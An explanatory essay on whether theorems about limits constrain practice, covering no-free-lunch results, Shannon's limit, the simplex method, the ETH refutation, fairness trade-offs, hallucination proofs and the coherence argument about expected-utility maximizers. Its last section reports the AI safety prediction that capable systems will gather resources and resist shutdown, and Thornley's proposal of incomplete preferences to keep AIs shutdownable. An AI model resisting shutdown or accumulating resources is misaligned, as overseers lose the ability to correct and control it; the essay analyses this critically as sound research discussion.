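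Each way of labeling 1,000 berries as safe or poisonous can be written as a string of 1,000 bits, and almost all such strings have no pattern to learn. A uniform average over problems therefore mostly measures how well algorithms predict coin tosses. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who applied the uniform assumption to the color of the sky would think it as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

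Real data are very different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the contents first, the compressed file was 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. If the collection had been a random file, the probability of compressing it to 393 megabytes would have been below 10 to the power of minus 1.29 billion.

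They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem directly from this counting argument. An accurate classifier can compress a list of labels, because the sender needs to transmit only the classifier and corrections to its mistakes. Suppose someone labels 10,000 items by tossing a coin, and a classifier gets 90% of them right. The corrections would take about 4,700 bits. A random list almost always needs about 10,000 bits, so describing the classifier must take at least about 5,300. A classifier can therefore do well on random labels only by storing a large part of the list, which doesn't help it label new items.

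*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) confirms that the theorem is compatible with successful learning. The paper tests a neural network on functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible settings of seven switches. The network's accuracy on unseen settings must average exactly 50% over all 2¹²⁸ such functions, but it did better than chance when the function was simple.

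### Simplicity bias in neural networks

An algorithm's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to choose among explanations of its data. If most real problems have simple patterns, a single bias towards simplicity should help with many of them. Goldblum and colleagues looked for this bias in several kinds of neural network.

Goldblum and colleagues first tested convolutional networks on data unlike the images they are designed for. The design relies on neighboring pixels being related and on a shape meaning the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising, and turned each row into an image by assigning every column to a pixel, so neighboring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted the labels well, and the researchers could compress the trained networks so much that their simplicity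 alone accounted for most of their success on new data. The bias towards simplicity evidently persisted outside images, though a method designed for tables might have done better.

Next, they measured how likely the language model GPT-3 was to produce number sequences of different complexity. They generated the sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became longer. The largest version of the model assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

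GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, which contains many simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested untrained GPT-2 models with random settings. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits from each model and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
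|---|---|
| Random digits | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models produced sequences that were simpler than random ones by about a third of a digit on average. That difference is far too consistent to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the 38 to 52 digits after training. An average can understate the bias, because the simplest sequences are so rare among random ones that they could become many times more common without changing it much. Even so, on this measure, nearly all of the models' preference for simple sequences came from their training data.

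The last experiment tested another common piece of advice, that small datasets need small models and large datasets need large ones. Goldblum and colleagues combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network, and ViT, a large one based on the transformer, using an adjustable weight. They penalized any weight on ViT so that the system would use ViT only when GoogLeNet did not fit the data. They tried this on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a large one, ImageNet.

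| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two of the datasets and came within about three percentage points of it on the third, CIFAR-100. Combining GoogLeNet with Swin, a different large network, removed that shortfall. This generality is modest, because the system contains two existing designs and all three tasks involve recognizing pictures. But it shows that one learner can adapt to datasets of very different sizes without anyone choosing a model for each.

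### A universal preference for simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter had earlier asked whether one inductive bias could be good for every problem with a pattern. Instead of treating all labelings as equally likely, they used a distribution that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. This distribution favors simple patterns of every kind, and does not single out those found in images, language or any other field.

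They prove that under this distribution some algorithm has an expected error below 50%, so there is a free lunch, in that one learner is better than another on average. But they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage could be tiny. They also describe an algorithm that chooses the simplest labeling consistent with the training data, and show that it does well on simple problems if the training examples are well chosen.

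How well a learner does depends heavily on which examples it sees. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings will see only the label 0. It will choose the simplest explanation, that every label is 0, and be wrong about the other eight. If the examples are picked at random, the learner will probably find the right rule.

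Practical methods can only approximate this algorithm, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorem, since they replaced one assumption about the distribution of problems with another. That is correct, but Lattimore and Hutter's assumption fits the evidence on real data much better.

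### What the theorems leave standing

Wolpert says that nobody should read the theorems as recommending a uniform distribution, which is only a mathematical tool. The more important result is a formula for how well an algorithm does under any distribution:

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

An algorithm does well if it performs best on the problems most likely to occur. Suppose the berries on the island are often all of one type, so that "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have probability 1/4 and the other six labelings have probability 1/12 each. The copying learner is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the reversing learner with probability 1/3.

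Wolpert also argues that knowing the distribution is not uniform isn't enough to justify preferring one algorithm to another. On another island, the two likely labelings might be those in which the red and blue berries match and the white ones differ. The reversing learner would then be right two thirds of the time. For every distribution that favors one algorithm, there is another that favors its rival. A scientist who prefers cross-validation to anti-cross-validation is therefore making an assumption about the world, and Wolpert says nobody has ever written this assumption down precisely.

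In 1996 Wolpert called the uniform distribution the average case and asked users of an algorithm to justify any other. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) object that this misplaces the burden of proof, because choosing a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They argue that this assumption also needs a justification, which Wolpert never gave.

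They defend a weaker conclusion that needs no distribution. Every algorithm that uses only data fails on some problem where another such algorithm succeeds. In the berry example, we can always pick the labeling that contradicts a learner's prediction, and a learner that predicts the opposite will be right. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a textbook version.

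But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods require the user to supply a model, or set of possible explanations, as well as data. A doctor predicting a disease might supply all formulas that add up a patient's weighted symptoms. The method then looks for the formula with the fewest errors in the data. Learning theorists can prove that, with enough randomly drawn patients, this works nearly as well as the best formula in the set, whereas picking the formula with the most errors does not. The doctor still has to judge whether the set contains a good formula, but that is a question about one disease and doesn't require a theory of all possible problems.

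The weaker conclusion also helps rule out bad explanations. The ability to represent almost any function can't by itself explain why neural networks learn well, though people sometimes say it does. The networks would have the same ability in a world of random labels, where they would learn nothing about new cases. A full explanation must therefore mention some regularity in the data that suits them.

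### General and specialized models in 2026

Specialized models used to do protein design. OpenAI trained one, GPT-4b micro, on protein data and describes it in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

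The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached, including at least one for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from different experiments. GPT-6.2, a general model, also had help from specialized models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for its structures and selected which designs to test. In a second experiment, it wrote new sequences for the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 (70%) worked.

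In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models have become competitive in a field where the folk advice would have ruled them out, but they have not yet made specialized models unnecessary.

In hurricane forecasting, a specialized model is clearly ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the company's model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the model had predicted storm tracks more accurately that year than every other publicly available model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October,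 conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

The hurricane model's lead is good evidence for training on weather records, but only weak evidence for the folk advice that each field needs its own learning algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems are about learning algorithms, while GPT-6 and the hurricane model are what such algorithms produce. Both are neural networks that developers trained on large amounts of data, GPT-6 mainly on text and the hurricane model on weather.

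## Do theorems about limits tell us what algorithms cannot do in practice?

The no-free-lunch theorems concern an average over every possible problem. Most other theorems about what algorithms can't do set a limit on one task, such as sending a message over a noisy channel or predicting who will commit another crime. Like Arrow's theorem, they often establish that something will go wrong but not how badly. How much a limit matters depends on whether it describes the worst case or the typical one, whether it still applies when an approximate solution is good enough, and whether anyone has proved its premises.

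### Shannon's limit on noisy channels

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry. Suppose a radio link sends ones and zeros, and noise flips each of them with probability p. The link's capacity, in bits of message per transmitted bit, is

C = 1 − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

If noise flips 11% of the bits, the capacity C is 0.5, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry about 500 bits of message. At any rate below capacity, some code can make errors as rare as the user likes if it works on long enough blocks of bits, but no code can do this at a rate above capacity.

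The obvious way to protect against noise is to repeat each bit. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate from 11% to 3.4%, and sending it five times reduces it to 1.1%. But more repetition slows the link down, and making errors very rare this way would require a transmission rate close to zero. Shannon proved that much better codes exist by showing that a code picked at random is usually good. The proof was little help to engineers, because nobody knew how to decode a long random code in a reasonable time.

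Costello and Forney write in *Channel Coding* that finding practical codes that approach the limit was the field's central objective for the next half century. *Hidden Markov Model Decoding for LDPC Codes* (2025) credits the turbo codes of 1993 as the first to come near it with a practical encoder and decoder. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) presented a code whose theoretical threshold was within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, so it needs about 0.1% more signal power than the minimum. In simulations, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 0.9% more power, with one wrong bit in a million.

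No code has crossed the limit. The theorem covers every possible code, and its main assumption is about the noise, which engineers can measure. The theorem concerns typical noise rather than the worst case. An opponent who chose which bits to flip could do more damage than random noise that flips the same number.

The simulation used blocks of ten million bits, but a phone can't wait for that many before it decodes a short instruction from the network. Polar codes, which 5G networks use for such instructions, provably approach capacity as blocks grow longer, but *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) points out that this doesn't mean they reach it at any fixed length. Shannon's formula also leaves out decoding time and energy. Bezner, Cil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G*, write that error-correcting performance alone is no longer the main measure of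 a code for mobile networks, and give weight to delay, battery life and the cost of chips.

### The simplex method and its worst case

A linear program is a problem such as choosing how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make to earn the most profit, given its flour and oven time. Each constraint cuts off part of the space of possible plans, leaving a region with flat sides. If there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighboring corner is better.

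In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a problem on which this takes extremely long. In one version, the aim is to make x_d as large as possible, subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

εx_{j−1} ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_{j−1} for j = 2, …, d

where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2. The region is a slightly squashed cube with 2^d corners. With three variables and ε = 1/4, the heights of the eight corners are 0, 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.75, 0.8125, 0.9375 and 1. Suppose the method always changes the lowest-numbered variable that improves the result. Starting from the bottom, it visits all eight corners in that order, although a single edge connects the lowest corner to the highest. With 50 variables it would take about a quadrillion steps.

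In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. Yet for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, theorists have found problems that take exponentially many steps. Someone who relied on those proofs would have rejected a very useful algorithm. The proofs also apply only to the simplex method. Other algorithms for linear programs have been guaranteed to run in polynomial time (no faster growth than a fixed power of the problem's size) since about 1980, but the simplex method remains one of the most popular.

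In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method is usually fast in practice despite its slow worst cases. In their model, an adversary chooses the worst linear program it can, and then random noise slightly changes every number in it. They proved that the expected running time of a version of the simplex method is then at most polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. On this account, small random changes to a slow case usually make it fast.

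The original bound was proportional to

σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶

For ten variables, ten constraints and noise of 0.1, the original bound is 10¹⁷¹, too large to predict any actual running time. Bach and Huiberts have reduced the bound on the number of steps to the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), for a new version of the method. Halving the noise multiplies the new bound by about 1.4, compared with about a billion for the original. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

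Even with better bounds, smoothed analysis assumes unrealistic noise. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) compare the model with the linear programs that people solve. Typically, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in a real problem are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to the zeros too. If noise is added only to the nonzero coefficients, the Klee–Minty problem can still take exponentially many steps. The theory's performance guarantees also improve with more noise, whereas solver manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a single constraint that weren't round numbers made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

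Before choosing their assumptions, Bach, Black and colleagues read textbooks, software manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. They found that real solvers allow tiny violations of the constraints, rely on users to scale their data sensibly, and often shift the constraints slightly on purpose. They included these features in their model and proved that a simplex method runs in expected polynomial time. The result is a more convincing explanation because they chose the assumptions before working on the proof. For the same reason, the oystercatcher researchers' count of barnacles was better evidence than a constraint invented to fit the birds' diet.

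A result from November 2026 supports this approach. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that any two corners of such a region are connected by a path whose length is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that OpenAI has disproved it. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't have a polynomial guarantee, whatever path it chooses. But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, sees little practical relevance, since real solvers don't visit only exact corners. The smallest counterexample from the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts consulted. Because solvers that shift the constraints do have a polynomial guarantee, Huiberts concludes that shifting them provably speeds up the method.

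### Generalization bounds

Learning theorists have proved limits on how much worse a program can do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, someone picks a model from a list of H candidates after seeing n randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The bound is useful for short lists and almost meaningless for large neural networks. For an image network with 1.65 million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 pictures, the list of possible networks has 2 to the power of 53 million entries, and the last term is about 19. This puts the upper limit on the network's error rate at about 1,900%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

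In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a better calculation of the same type could not solve the problem. They trained a network of about this size on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and it labeled all of them correctly. On new pictures it was 86% to 89% accurate, depending on the training method. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the network again learned all 50,000, but its accuracy on new pictures was about 10%, which is chance.

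The network's design and its training error were the same in both cases. Any valid bound that uses only those two facts must therefore allow for the 90% error on new data that the random labels produce. Such a bound is correct, but it describes the worst possible labels, and the labels on real pictures are much easier to learn.

More useful bounds depend on the particular network that training produced. If someone can describe that network in b bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, b ln 2 can replace ln H. To bring the last term down to 0.2 with 50,000 pictures, the description would have to fit into about 5,800 bits, or some 700 bytes. Networks compress surprisingly well, as Goldblum and colleagues found with their tables formatted as images. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method to guarantee error rates of at most 16% to 22% for small networks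 on a simplified task of reading handwritten digits, where the actual rates were about 3%. By 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had obtained meaningful guarantees for LLaMA 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, though these concern how well it predicts text like its training data, not whether it can do a user's task.

Bounds of this type help to explain why a network generalizes, but a developer who only wants to know how well it works can more easily test it on fresh pictures. Testing one finished model is the case H = 1, where the formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence for 10,000 pictures. The guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures.

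### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many proofs that a problem is hard assume that another problem, usually 3-SAT, is hard. In 3-SAT, we have n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, and we want to know whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. One rule might require switch 4 to be on unless switch 7 or switch 9 is off. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

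Researchers then proved hundreds of results showing that, if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve a particular problem faster than a certain bound. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

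In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time of roughly

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered, and a computer-checked version of the proof.

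*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Counting them would be easier if the rules shared no switch, because we could count each part separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total is then 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the rules share no switch and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to T = 0 and recovers the true count, 5. Most of the difficulty is in doing this for many interlinked rules without spending more time computing the slopes than the splitting saves.

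The refutation changes nothing for any puzzle that a computer could store. If C were 3, the formula would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the switches and rules number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

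The theorems that assume ETH are still valid, since they have the form "if ETH, then this". They are no longer evidence for their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes this point and adds that the new algorithm does not help with the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

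*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on ETH survive in slightly weaker form under a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm is consistent with that claim, because its exponent eventually exceeds n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. One result that survives concerns finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. Under ETH, the exponent in the running time had to grow at least as fast as √n. Under the older hypothesis, it must grow faster than n to any fixed power below one half, such as n^0.49.

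The older hypothesis is also unproved, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that the main conjectures behind this type of result were all refuted within a few weeks of each other. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, which was conjectured to require about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier saying that people believed this mainly because many researchers had tried and failed to do better, which the note did not count as mathematical evidence. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), reduced the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the work.

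The failed attempts correctly suggested that nobody would soon have a much faster program for practical use. But they were a poor guide to whether an algorithm existed that would save 1%, or that would start to help at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹.

### Fairness between groups with different base rates

Courts in parts of the United States use scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such scores can't be fair in several reasonable senses at once. In Chouldechova's version, a test flags some people as high risk. Within a group, let p be the share of people who reoffend (the base rate), v the share of flagged people who reoffend (the precision), and h the share of reoffenders the test flags (the hit rate).

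For each person in the group there are ph correct flags and ph/v flags in total, so there are ph(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing by the share of people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × h

If a test has the same precision and hit rate for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for them must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, where precision and hit rate are both 80%.

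| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 400 | 240 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 700 = 8.6% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, and no adjustment can equalize all three measures exactly.

A model can still come close to equality on all three measures. If the hit rates are 77% in group A and 83% in group B, and the precisions are 83% and 77%, then the false-positive rates are 15.8% and 10.6%. The groups differ by at most about six points on each measure. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues showed that allowing a small margin often makes many such models available, even when base rates differ moderately, and found examples in experiments on five real datasets.

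Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem: nearly meeting all their fairness conditions at once requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible because "nearly" allows a wide range of values. If group B's base rate were 10%, the same hit rates and precisions would produce false-positive rates 13 points apart. Whether a six-point gap is tolerable is a moral question, and the answer may be different for a prison sentence and an advertisement.

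People can also use the theorem to excuse disparities that it does not make unavoidable. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, a ratio of 1.9. The base rates of reoffending were about 51% and 39%. With those base rates, the formula gives a ratio of 1.6 if precision and hit rate are equal for both groups. The hit rates differed, however, because the score identified 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Part of the disparity therefore came from how the score worked in that county and not from the arithmetic that applies to every score.

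### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. Their argument resembles the one in which a labeling of berries contradicts whatever a learner predicts. They list all the models and define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

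The proof allows the correct answers to be any function a computer could calculate, including one designed to contradict the models. It also counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts the same as an invented date. The theorem is true under those premises, but it gives no information about how often a model will be wrong about questions people ask.

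In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of those are about people who appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the next statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the data. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, will therefore make statements about unfamiliar people roughly 20% of the time. It has no way to know their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

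This result predicts a hallucination rate from something measurable, but only for a model that imitates its training text faithfully. Developers train models further before releasing them, and can teach them to decline to answer. In a 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

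"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted three points for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 2.2 points on average, and the model would do better to decline unless it was more than 75% sure.

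OpenAI's figures from September 2025 show how much this choice can matter. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model was two points less accurate but made about a third as many errors. It declined to answer more often, yet it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it tried to answer. The test is also unusually hard, because it includes only questions that an earlier OpenAI model had answered wrongly at least once.

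## Must a capable AI become an expected-utility maximizer?

Researchers can check a proof about hallucination against existing language models. AI safety researchers have also used theorems to predict how systems much more capable than any that existed when they wrote would behave. Their best-known prediction is that such systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, and many of them infer from this that the systems will gather resources and resist shutdown.

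### The coherence argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. In Omohundro's view, a system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

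1. An agent is open to sure losses unless its choices maximize expected utility for some utility function.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will avoid sure losses.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

An agent suffers a sure loss in this sense if another available strategy would have given it more of something it values and no less of anything else. Yudkowsky's example is a woman named Alice who trades fruit.

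| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She trades 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| She trades 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Someone who trades eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and the other for three, ends up with three fewer apples and just as many oranges as she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, but she then sells both oranges for less. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, rearranging the trades in some way would leave the agent better off. He presents this as one of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility.

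### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that no theorem states the first premise. Thornley looked up the results that people usually cite for it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences maximize expected utility if and only if they obey four axioms | Any mention of losses |
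| Dutch book theorems | Someone can lead an agent into bets that lose for certain if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An agent with complete and transitive preferences avoids dominated strategies if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

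*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's forecast, mistakenly describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a proof that others can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility.

Philosophers have separate money-pump arguments for the axioms, which Johan Gustafsson collected in a 2022 book. But these arguments rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on whether an agent must be able to compare every pair of options.

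### An agent with incomplete preferences

Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she valued them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still can't decide, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences violate completeness.

Let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg with a $1 fee, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference means equal utility, A and A-minus must both have the same utility as B, but A must also have a higher utility than A-minus.

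A trader offers to swap her egg for the album, and then to swap the album back for the egg, for a fee. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with the egg she started with, less the fee. She can avoid this by following a policy Thornley suggests, which is never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, this policy rules out paying to get it back, so she keeps the album.

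The policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she preferred an option the policy forbids at the second stage to the one it allows. The forbidden option must be worse than something she turned down earlier, so the allowed option must be worse still. She would then have foreseen that everything at the second stage was worse than what she had, and would never have made the first swap.

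This is a counterexample to the first premise. The woman avoids every money pump that exploits her incomplete preferences, and she still doesn't maximize expected utility.

### Replies to Thornley

Some readers objected mainly to the title. Oliver Habryka compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's conditions might not hold. Thornley replied that people could call the theorems whatever they liked, but that the premise was still false. Habryka also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter suggested an AI that falls back on a default action in unfamiliar situations and so won't trade the default for anything else.

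Charlie Steiner's more substantial objection is that an agent with this policy will gradually come to look as if its preferences were complete. After the woman gives up the egg for the album, she will always refuse the egg with the fee, just as if she preferred the album to it. After enough choices, she would treat every pair of options this way. Thornley accepts this but replies that it could take a very long time or never happen. After a single swap, she could still choose either one when offered the album and the egg, or the album and the egg with an extra dollar.

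One commenter found a flaw in the policy. Suppose an agent turns down $100 for a lottery ticket, the ticket wins nothing, and someone then offers her $90 for it. Under the policy, she must refuse, because $90 is less than the $100 she turned down. Thornley therefore restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since the earlier choice.

These replies do not refute the counterexample, but it shows only that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences. It is not evidence that training will produce such an agent. Thornley has since proposed that developers deliberately give AI systems incomplete preferences so that the systems let people shut them down.

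Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but rejects the first premise because of continuity. Suppose an agent fears some outcome so much that it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This violates continuity and may look foolish, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk for each penny, so it never suffers a sure loss. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might behave this way.

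### Would a capable AI avoid every sure loss?

The case for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and losing resources for nothing is incompetent. Bales agrees that this effort should reduce such losses, but doubts that it will eliminate them. Company boards face ruthless competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably the cycles cost them little, or voting has other advantages. (Cycles also seem to be rare, at least in national elections.)

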